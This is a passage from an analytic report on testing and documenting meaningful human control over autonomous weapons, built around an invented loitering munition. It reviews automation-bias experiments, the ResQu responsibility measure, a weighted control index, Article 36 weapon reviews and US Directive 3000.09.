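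The number of missions affects the risk in the same way. Ten munitions that each search a different 10-square-kilometre area have the same combined risk of a false match as one that searches all 100 square kilometres. An army could accurately report a 2 per cent risk per mission and still face about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match over ten missions.

### Cook's test of time, geography and discernment

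Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposed using three factors to decide whether a weapon is under meaningful human control. Cook, a lawyer in the US Air Force, thought that the phrase was useless without a more precise meaning. The factors are:

1. Time: how long after people lose the ability to abort or divert the weapon could it still strike?
2. Geography: how large is the area where it may strike, and what is there?
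3. Discernment: how well does it distinguish its target, and the circumstances around it, before attacking?

A reviewer considers the criteria together, and a weapon that does badly on one or two must do well on the rest. Anti-personnel landmines do very badly on discernment and on time, since they can explode decades after being laid. They would probably fail unless soldiers laid them only where there were no civilians and removed them promptly. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, does well because it flies for only a few minutes and tracks a designated aircraft. Cook placed a planned submarine-hunting vessel, which might operate for 90 days without human contact, between the two. Regular check-ins, a smaller patrol area or a narrower profile would improve its result.

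The test's questions are sensible, but they do not produce a measure. Time and area have units, but discernment has to be judged, and Cook gives no scoring scale, weights or pass mark. For the invented munition, the time is a few seconds of diving if the link works and up to an hour if it fails. The area is 100 square kilometres of farmland. The munition recognises radar signals fairly well but cannot recognise a farmhouse. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether the munition passes.

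Cook conceded that the test leaves a large grey area that governments would probably exploit, and that people could argue endlessly about the weights. Cook defended it on the grounds that the law of war already relies on equally vague balancing, as in the proportionality rule, and that lawyers are used to it. That is a fair defence of the test as a legal standard, but it doesn't help someone compare two weapons.

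A more serious problem is that discernment is an ability of the machine, yet the test lets it make up for a lack of human control. A weapon with superb sensors could pass while roaming for weeks beyond anyone's reach. The AMRAAM also benefits from the fact that a person has usually picked out the aircraft it chases, which the three factors do not measure separately.

One factor can be traded against another for a single, well-defined risk, such as the expected number of false matches. That number is the density of look-alikes multiplied by the area, the number of passes and the error rate, so halving the area compensates for doubling the error rate if the other figures stay the same. The calculation doesn't include how many people each mistake would kill, so it can't replace the separate entries in the record.

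### Whether limits give anyone judgement over an attack

Critics can object that limits on targets, area and time manage risk without giving anyone judgement over a particular attack. A minefield in an empty, well-guarded desert may never harm a civilian, but nobody decides on each explosion. A commander can also know that a munition has a 2 per cent chance of a false match without having considered the family living next to the radar it will hit. Article 36, which favours limits on area and duration, accepts that they "do not, of themselves, ensure adequate information".

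The reply is that limits make judgement possible by reducing the number of attacks someone has to consider. The ICRC also relies on this argument in its reading of the law. If the munition can operate for only six minutes in an area with one known radar and two look-alikes, a commander can examine all three sites, find out who lives nearby, and decide whether a strike on each would be acceptable. Judging everything the weapon might do is then close to judging a particular attack.

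The reply is convincing only if someone actually looks. A tight boundary gives a commander the opportunity to judge, but a busy or careless commander may not take it. Boulanin and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they require users to exercise judgement and intent as well as be reasonably certain of the effects. They also say that earlier human involvement cannot replace control measures at the point of use.

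An assessor can check this by asking how many possible strike sites someone examined before launch. Suppose intelligence staff know of three enemy radars in the invented munition's 100-square-kilometre area, as well as the 20 look-alikes. If they studied only the surroundings of the three radars, the record should read "3 of 23 known sites examined". It should also include whether the enemy's radars are mobile, because a radar on a truck could be next to any house in the area by the time the munition finds it.

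## Testing whether operators can exercise control

After launch, the operator of the invented munition can intervene only by pressing a button to stop an attack within 15 seconds of its announcement. An engineer can check in an afternoon that the button works, but testing whether operators can use it well takes much longer. They have to notice the announcement, interpret the image, recognise that something is wrong and press the button in time, possibly after 50 minutes in which nothing has happened.

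In June 2018, the ICRC met with independent experts on robotics and AI to see what militaries could learn from civilian machines. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) draws on that meeting and lists three things a supervisor needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communications link. Even with all three, supervision is "not a panacea", according to the report, because supervisors may trust the machine too readily or lose track of events. They may also feel less responsible for harm because a machine stands between them and the victim, an effect known as the moral buffer.

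The paper also distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well its performance in a particular circumstance can be anticipated. An operator might know that a munition is right 99 times in 100 but not know which attack will go wrong. A good test therefore checks whether operators know the system's error rate and can recognise the situations in which it is likely to fail.

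### What the operator sees and understands

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers often measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which they freeze a simulation, hide the screen and ask the person questions.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) used it with 31 people who controlled a swarm of robots from a tablet. The researchers paused the task twice and asked 14 questions each time. They told participants to answer "I don't know" if they were unsure. This instruction is worth copying because a lucky guess looks the same as knowledge in the results.

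The result can also depend on when the assessor freezes the task. *FleetScape* (2026) tested six expert drone pilots as they supervised a fleet inspecting buildings. It froze the task during normal flight, during a GPS fault, and during a GPS fault that coincided with drones returning to land. Each time, it asked the pilots which buildings had drones working on them and how many drones had stopped. A supervisor may answer perfectly in calm conditions but lose track of the fleet when two things happen at once, so an assessor who tests only calm conditions will probably overestimate control.

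For the invented munition, an assessor could freeze the simulation five seconds after an announcement and ask:

- What has the munition selected, and what else is within 50 metres of it?
- When did someone last check the area for civilians?
- How many seconds are left to stop the attack?
- What will the munition do if the link fails now?

The last answer is easy to forget because it comes from a briefing rather than the screen. The assessor can check the other answers against the simulator's records.

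Freezes interrupt the task, and operators learn from the questions what to watch, so each crew should face only a few freezes, with varied questions. A correct answer doesn't prove that the operator would have stopped a bad attack, because they may notice the farmhouse next to the radar but assume that the commander has already considered it.

### Whether there is enough time

The munition's specification gives the operator 15 seconds, but if the image takes two seconds to arrive and the stop command takes one second to reach the munition, the operator has only 12 seconds to decide. The assessor should measure these delays over the real link and then test operators with the time that is left, because results from a longer window don't carry over. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, raises concerns about commanders who have ninety seconds to judge a target that AI has recommended,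 which is six times as long as the munition allows.

*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test whether operators can exercise control. Participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. When a critical situation arose, an alarm signalled that they were now in charge. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared, some greyed out in certain versions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the final trial every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The researchers did this to study how people judged their own responsibility after a bad outcome. In a weapon test, a similar trial would show whether operators recognise that they have no good option and whether they report it.

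An average response time can hide how often operators respond too late. Suppose operators have 12 seconds to stop a faulty attack, and half of them take six seconds while the other half take 14. The average is ten seconds, which is within the limit, but half of the attacks go ahead. Leaving out operators who never respond makes the average look better still. The assessor should report the share of faulty attacks that operators stopped in time, and count late and missing responses separately.

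Workload affects whether operators can exercise control. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports two online studies of workload, one with small changes in the number of drones and one with sudden large jumps. Participants had to identify the colour of a drone that had disappeared and then rate their workload. Measuring both performance and perceived workload is sensible because people can feel comfortable while missing things, or overloaded while performing well.

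The number of systems per operator should be tested separately. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored either eight ground vehicles or 14 drones for hazards. They only had to observe and report, so such a study can't show how many weapons one person could supervise while also deciding whether to stop attacks.

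The demands on an operator can grow quickly with the number of munitions. Suppose one operator supervises *n* of the invented munitions for an hour, and each announces one attack at a random moment. The chance that at least two announcements come within 15 seconds of each other is 1 − (1 − (*n* − 1) × 15/3,600)^*n*.

| Munitions per operator | Chance that two veto windows overlap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% |
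| 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 81% |

An operator who copes easily with one munition may have to judge two attacks at once in about a third of missions with ten munitions. The real figure could be higher, because enemy radars may switch on together when a raid begins. Testers should schedule overlapping attack announcements instead of waiting for them to occur by chance.

### When the link fails

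*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of human-swarm teams in crisis management, includes a checklist question about what a swarm keeps doing when it loses its link to the operator. The question applies equally to weapons. For the invented munition, the answer may be in the manual, but a test should confirm it by cutting the link at several points: before the munition finds a radar, during the 15 seconds, and just after the operator has pressed stop.

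A stop command that never reaches the munition is easy to overlook, because the operator knows they pressed the button and may report the attack as stopped. The control station should show whether the munition has acknowledged the command, and the test should record how long operators take to notice when it hasn't.

A partial failure of the video feed may be worse than a complete one, because a black screen at least shows the operator that something is wrong. If the video freezes, the operator may spend all the time available to intervene studying an image of an empty road after a bus has entered it. An assessor can test how operators handle outdated video by delaying the feed by ten seconds without telling the crew.

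### Experiments on automation bias

People can respond badly to a machine's advice in two ways. Automation bias makes them accept advice that they should reject, and algorithm aversion makes them reject advice that they should accept. The second can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*

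Two of those three researchers had earlier run the broadest experiment on the subject, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

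How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. They may be right, but the advice was randomly correct or incorrect, and changing an answer after correct advice isn't a mistake. The estimates therefore show how much the advice influenced people, not how much it misled them.

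In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study, this time analysing good and bad advice separately. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture for themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, against 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores. Allowing for practice scores matters because the cadets were much better at the task, averaging 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing.

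(The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent. These seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. This is less convincing, because they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it covered every easier round with AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and sensibly kept their answer. If so, much of what the study counted as aversion was agreement with the AI.

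*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger tendency to give in when a robot disagreed. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

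| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, the robot's disagreement left participants doing worse than chance. How far this was irrational is debatable. They were unsure of their own answers, received no feedback on the robot's accuracy, and in the second experiment rated its ability above their own. Deferring to an adviser who seems more competent can be reasonable. But the robot had told them it was fallible, and its constant disagreement might have given them reason for suspicion. Either way, the result is worrying for an assessor, because a veto is of little use if operators can't tell when the machine is wrong.

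### Military experiments point the other way

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a targeting system that recommends strikes and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

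Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it could become conventional wisdom without evidence. This is a fair point, and he acknowledges that his own result comes from a single study with clear limitations. One limitation for testing control is that the study measured willingness to approve a strike, which isn't the same as the ability to recognise a bad one. Someone could approve fewer recommendations from an AI than from a colleague and still approve the ones that are wrong. Likewise, if more detail makes people approve more strikes, that is an improvement only if the additional strikes are sound.

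*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which officer cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues from inside a shelter 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 short video clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels on the screen, some had deliberately incorrect ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets, with the same result.

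The object in the stranger's hands mattered far more. In one set of the clearer clips, replacing a rifle with an unusually shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94 to 32 per cent, meaning that most cadets would have shot a person holding a camera. An assessor who looked only for automation bias would have missed this error, which was the most dangerous in the experiment.

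The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that labels have no effect, particularly with only 27 participants. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated probability of correctly shooting an armed soldier was 70 per cent without a label and 87 per cent with an incorrect one. That gap is large, but in a sample this small it could be due to chance. According to an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, it would also be too hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real battles.

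The Australian cadets could mostly see for themselves what was happening and ignored the labels, whereas Holbrook's participants had to recall a symbol shown briefly and deferred to the machine. This suggests that people rely on a machine most when their own view is poor, which would reconcile the results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A test of the invented munition should therefore use images as grainy and brief as the ones its operators will get in the field.

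With a veto, the munition's operator follows bad advice by doing nothing, which is partly why Sharkey rejected short vetoes. People in the aircraft and robot experiments had to change their answer to follow bad advice, so the low rates of switching in the aircraft experiments may overstate how well a veto would work.

### What volunteers cannot show about trained crews

A member of the public who spends a few minutes on an unfamiliar task can't stand in for a crew that has trained on one weapon for months. The crew knows what a normal image looks like and has procedures to follow, and its members can ask one another for help. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and call for studies with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

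Cadets are closer to real operators, but most are still students. Only four of the 81 in the Australian experiments reported any combat experience. The West Point cadets received a small course bonus for completing a survey that took about 12 minutes. Neither group had worked a night shift or faced an inquiry after a mistaken strike.

Trained crews do not always do better. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A crew that has watched a munition pick the right radar 200 times may have learned not to check its choices. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation can create the problem by instructing staff, in its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who then lets a bad attack through may be doing what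 the unit expects, and a test of individual psychology would not reveal that.

These studies are useful for deciding what to test, but the figure for a particular weapon has to come from testing the crews who will use it, working under their real procedures.

### Planting faulty attacks

The most direct test is to insert faulty attacks into a simulation and count how many the operators stop. The faults should cover the ways the munition could plausibly go wrong, such as attacking a weather radar that matches the target profile, a decoy in a residential street, or a genuine military radar beside an occupied farmhouse. In the last case, the attack may be unlawful even though the munition has recognised the radar correctly.

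The test also needs plenty of sound attacks, because an operator who stopped every attack would catch every fault but make the weapon useless. If operators stopped 62 per cent of both the faulty and the sound attacks, they would have shown no ability to tell them apart.

Suppose that operators of the invented munition stop 31 of 50 planted faulty attacks (62 per cent), press the veto button too late in seven and never press it in 12. A longer veto window might help with the late responses but do little for the 12 cases in which nobody reacted. Those operators may have needed a better image, more training or clearer authority to refuse.

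With only 50 trials, the result depends partly on luck. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 74 per cent. If assessors repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the operators' true rate.

The report should include the interval because the single figure can mislead whoever has to act on it. Suppose a ministry requires operators to stop at least 60 per cent of faulty attacks. A reported 62 per cent would appear to meet that requirement, even though the data are also compatible with operators who miss more than half. Comparisons can mislead in the same way. If a new display raised the result to 36 of 50, or 72 per cent, the interval would be about 58 to 83 per cent, and the test would be too small to show whether the improvement was real. Narrowing the interval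 to about five percentage points either side of 62 per cent would take around 360 faulty attacks.

The interval may also be too narrow. The calculation treats the 50 attacks as independent, but if ten operators each faced five of them, one very alert person could account for several successes. If each operator's results had a correlation of 0.3, the 50 trials would carry about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 42 to 79 per cent. Testing more operators is usually better than giving the same few people more trials.

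A confidence interval does not account for the differences between a test and a war. Crews who know that an assessor has planted faults will look for them. If a quarter of the simulated attacks are faulty, crews will soon expect trouble, whereas in the field they might see one fault in 100 attacks. At that rate, a test would need about 5,000 simulated attacks to include 50 faults, which few armies would pay for. A reasonable compromise is to plant faults sparingly during routine training over several months, without announcing which sessions count. The report should then state how common the faults were and what the crews had heard about them.

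### Estimating the operator's own contribution

Planting faults in a system shows whether operators can correct it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) instead proposes a way to measure how much of what a system does comes from the person rather than the automation. It defines responsibility as a person's causal contribution to the outcome, not blame or legal liability.

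The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits. A choice between two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two outcomes happens 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

Let Z be what the system finally does, such as attacking or holding fire, and let Y be the machine's classification of the object. The human share is

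Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the machine concluded. In the general version, Y includes everything the machine measured, inferred and selected. In the model, all of the remaining uncertainty is attributed to the person. The share is 0 if the outcome always matches the machine's advice, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the outcome has no connection with the advice.

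Douer and Meyer applied this measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator who makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has an independent source of information. Even under these favourable assumptions, the human share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The share was this low because a rational operator with poor information mostly follows a good machine, even with full authority to overrule it.

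That is a strong argument against treating a human in the loop as sufficient evidence of control. In the model, the operator would have a larger role with, for example, a separate camera that shows things the munition's radar detector cannot detect.

But a higher share isn't necessarily better. Suppose the machine advises "attack" in half of all cases and "hold fire" in the other half. The operator follows the advice except in 5 per cent of cases, chosen at random. Attacks still make up half of the outcomes, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

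−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The human share is therefore about 0.29, although the operator has added no judgement. If the machine gives correct advice 95 per cent of the time, these random departures reduce the system's accuracy to 90.5 per cent. An operator who departed from the advice whenever it was wrong, and only then, would raise accuracy to 100 per cent. If the machine's errors were evenly divided between the two kinds of advice, that operator's share would also be about 0.29.

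The score gives even stranger results in other cases. An operator who tossed a coin each time would score 1, while one who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would score 0, because the advice would predict the outcome perfectly. A vigilant operator who checked every attack would also score 0 if the machine happened to make no mistakes during the test, even if that operator would have caught any mistake.

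Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure how much the operator causes the outcomes, and the random operator did cause some of them. The problem doesn't arise in their weapon example because the operator departs from the advice only for good reasons. But real people get tired, slip and press the wrong button, so a share calculated from their records includes the influence of their mistakes. An assessor can tell whether the operator's influence was helpful only by comparing the operator's decisions with the correct ones.

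The model also leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. It can give the same score to a system that waits for approval and to one that attacks unless someone objects, since both may have the same pattern of advice and outcomes. The score therefore omits much of what an assessor needs to know about a weapon with a 15-second veto. The model also assumes that operators' behaviour is stable, but operators learn and lose concentration. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it settles.

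Finally, the result depends on which cases the assessor counts. Suppose the invented munition encounters 100 transmitters in simulated flights and proposes to attack 20 of them. The operator vetoes two of those attacks and cannot order an attack on the other 80 transmitters. Counting all 100 transmitters gives a human share of about 0.14. Counting only the 20 proposed attacks gives a share of 1, because the machine's advice is then always "attack" and any difference in outcome comes from the operator. A manufacturer could truthfully publish the second figure, so anyone who quotes a ResQu score should state which cases it covers and report the planted-fault result with it.

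## Combining the results and writing the report

After the tests, the assessor of the invented munition has a set of levels, a record of limits and the operators' results. The assessor can summarise them by merging them into one weighted score, setting a minimum standard for each dimension of control, or presenting a control profile, which keeps a separate entry for each function or dimension.

### How a weighted score works

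In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) proposed an index of meaningful human control for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted a score that people could compare across systems and test against a legal standard. An assessor scores the weapon from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, multiplies each score by that dimension's weight and adds up the results.

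| Dimension | Weight | What earns 0 | What earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | Nobody documented how the weapon behaves before deploying it | Testers described its behaviour in all the conditions of use |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The state deploying it cannot tell how it will select targets | The state can list every possible target in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any time |
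| Time | 0.10 | An action becomes visible only as it becomes irreversible | People have hours or more to intervene |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log survives | An outside body can review a log of every action |

The pass mark comes from an imaginary borderline system. Its override score depends on the proportionality rule. If *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, the borderline system scores 1 − 1/*R* on override. With *R* set at 15, that is about 0.933. Its other four scores depend on the rule of distinction. They all equal π, the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian, which the paper sets at 0.85. Those four dimensions have a combined weight of 0.70, so the threshold is

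0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × (1 − 1/15) = 0.595 + 0.280 = 0.875

A weapon that scores less than 0.875 must be worse than the borderline system on at least one dimension. But a weapon that scores more can also be worse on one. Suppose it gets full marks for everything except override, where it gets 0.60:

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

This weapon passes, although its override score of 0.60 is far below the 0.933 that the paper derives for that dimension. A score of 0.60 is only slightly better than 0.5, which on the paper's scale describes a weapon whose abort command needs a channel that may be unavailable in operation.

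Nayak and colleagues give this example themselves. They require a check of each dimension alongside the total, and they call the weights and threshold values illustrative. Elsewhere they argue, less carefully, that because a higher score on any dimension never lowers the total, "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total". That holds only if the other scores stay the same. With these weights, losing 0.10 on override lowers the total by 0.03, and gaining 0.12 on understanding offsets that loss.

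The threshold is hard to defend. No court has adopted a ratio of 15, as acknowledged in the paper. Using π as the required score for understanding is stranger, because the chance that a target is civilian and the quality of a test programme are different kinds of quantity. If every possible target were certain to be military, π would be 0, and the borderline system would need no understanding, prediction, time or audit. A commander also could not normally lawfully attack an object that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian, however good the control.

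Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical defensive system with a kill switch and regular outside review scored 0.91 and was the only one to pass.

Nayak and colleagues then had three instances of a language model score the same cases, using the scoring criteria and one-line summaries. The three agreed closely, but all of them put the hypothetical system between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that it remains uncertain whether any deployable system would pass. They also take the close agreement as a sign that the criteria largely determine the scores. That seems too generous, because copies of one model probably share the same tendencies. Their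 scores for the real operations also differed from the paper's by 0.20 on average, which is a big difference for an index with a pass mark given to three decimal places.

The index is also insensitive to factors that matter greatly for a physical weapon. Suppose the invented munition scored 0.5 for understanding, prediction, override and audit, and 0.1 for time because its veto window lasts only 15 seconds, giving a total of 0.46. Cutting the window to one second would reduce the time score to roughly 0 and the total to 0.45, even though the operator could no longer stop anything in practice.

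### Minimum standards and control profiles

A minimum standard for every dimension prevents good results in one area from hiding a failure in another. Under this rule, the weapon that scored 0.60 on override would fail. Averaging the levels from an autonomy scale can hide failures in the same way as the weighted index, and it also treats ranks as if the intervals between them were equal.

Each additional minimum standard makes it more likely that an adequate weapon will fail at least one by chance. If a weapon meets five standards, and each test has an independent 95 per cent chance of showing this, the weapon will pass all five tests only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5). Rejecting an adequate weapon may be better than accepting an inadequate one, but a buyer should know about this risk before rejecting a system that narrowly fails one test.

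Fixed minimums can also rule out sensible trade-offs. A weapon that reacts to a broad range of objects might be acceptable for five minutes in an empty stretch of sea, while one with a very narrow target profile could be allowed to operate for longer. The minimum for one dimension therefore has to depend on the others and on the intended use, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules. An army might require that a munition hold fire if it doesn't have a working link.

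A control profile loses the least information, since it can show that the operator has a veto when the link works and no veto when the link fails. But it doesn't give an overall judgment, so a minister who receives a dozen separate entries has to work out which of them matter, and a manufacturer can advertise only the best one.

It is probably best to keep the profile as the record and apply minimum standards to it, without calculating a total. Whoever is responsible for the decision should write down the standards before the tests, because it is tempting to set a pass mark just below a known result. The report should record each standard as met, not met or not shown. If the standard were 60 per cent, the 62 per cent that the munition's operators achieved would count as "not shown", because the test was too small to settle whether they met it.

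### Combining figures into a single risk

Some results can legitimately be multiplied, because they are probabilities of successive steps towards the same outcome. With 20 look-alikes in its search area, the invented munition has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match, and its operators failed to stop 38 per cent of the planted faulty attacks. If no real radar is present, and a stopped attack ends the mission, the chance of a false attack that nobody stops is

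0.18 × 0.38 ≈ 0.07, or about 7 per cent

The first condition matters because the munition might otherwise use its only warhead on a real radar. The second matters less than one might expect. If the munition resumed its search after each veto, the risk would be 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.38)^20, or about 7.3 per cent.

Several other things could change the result much more:

- The operator test was small. The interval for missed attacks runs from about 26 to 52 per cent, which puts the combined risk between 5 and 9 per cent.
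- The false-match rate is even less certain. If the recorded 1 per cent means three false matches in 300 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.9 per cent. That alone puts the combined risk between 2.5 and 17 per cent.
- The machine and the operator may make the same mistakes. The planted faults included several kinds of error, and a weather radar that fools the detector may also look convincing on the screen. If operators missed 70 per cent of attacks on look-alikes, the risk would be about 13 per cent.
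- If the link fails and the preset rule allows attacks, nobody can veto anything and the risk returns to 18 per cent.

If ten such missions were independent, the chance of at least one unstopped false attack would be about 51 per cent. The figure also leaves out attacks on real radars beside occupied houses, which could easily be the greater danger to civilians. It is useful for comparing options, such as a smaller search area and a better display, as long as nobody treats it as the level of human control.

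### What a weapon review asks for

Assessors can rarely choose the form of the report freely, because they usually write it first for an official procedure. The most widely required procedure is the weapon review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method or require governments to publish the result.

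A review can therefore conclude that a weapon is lawful in some circumstances without establishing how much control anyone has over it. In Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the campaign group of that name proposed questions to fill this gap. They fall into four areas:

- On technology, reviewers would ask whether the parts that identify, select and attack targets are predictable, reliable and transparent, including how the system sorts objects into categories.
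- On information, they would ask what else fits the target profile, and whether a commander can understand the area and period well enough to judge the specific attacks that might follow.
- On intervention, they would ask how long the system operates, how many times it can apply force, what it reports back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its settings after launch.
- On accountability, they would ask whether the procedures allow for command responsibility, and who answers for the technical performance of each component.

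The invented munition would do badly on intervention because it sends the operator an image only after it has found a match, and nobody can change its search area during the flight. A strength of the questions is that the answers would be just as poor if the manufacturer called the munition a defensive weapon.

Article 36 acknowledged that the questions don't clearly separate enough control from too little. It also argued that weapon reviews can't solve the problem alone. Reviewers test weapons against existing law, and the group wanted a new legal obligation to ensure human control so that reviewers would have to examine that control. Some governments replied that existing law and national reviews were sufficient. They are partly right, because the law already contains duties that people can perform only with some control. But a reviewer who thinks the law requires only that lawful use be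 possible has little reason to run an operator test.

Article 36's advice about when to review a weapon again is less controversial. The group gives the example of an armed drone that a person controls directly. If engineers reconfigured the drone to take its orders to fire from a separate computer system, it would look the same, but people would have far less control over it. Article 36 wanted the whole system reviewed again in such cases, and after changes to sensors or software. A report should therefore give the software version and configuration that the assessor examined.

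### The US approval procedure

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons in addition to the ordinary legal review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must do so before fielding.

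AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an unofficial copy of the directive in a database of AI policies, gives the full text of the seven checks for each stage. Before development, the officials look mainly at designs and plans. They verify that the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that it accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The system must also complete its attacks within the time and area its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator for further input.

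Before fielding the weapon, the officials need evidence that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that its interface, training and procedures support human judgment. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in how and where people use it.

The invented munition would need both approvals if the United States bought it, because it is an offensive weapon that searches for its own targets. Its two-kilometre navigation drift could be a serious obstacle, since a munition that can't detect that it has left the approved area can't respond by stopping or requesting help. The operators' 62 per cent would be harder to judge, because the directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability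 for autonomy but gives no figure for how often operators must catch a mistake.

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends partly on its intended use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against urgent or massed attacks are exempt if they attack only objects. So are similar weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Someone still has to document why the exemption applies. An exempt rocket-defence gun would need specific approval before a commander could set it to fire at people.

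This is a reasonable way to decide which weapons deserve the most senior attention, but an exemption does not show that people have enough control. An "operator-supervised" weapon is designed to let operators end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, and the definition does not specify how many seconds they need.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also relies on intentions, since the weapon must be "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Tan points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous in service only because doctrine and policy require it. A report should list every mode the software supports and state which modes the rules allow and who could switch between them.

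The directive does not cover cyber weapons, for which Nayak and colleagues built their index. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

### The order to revise the directive

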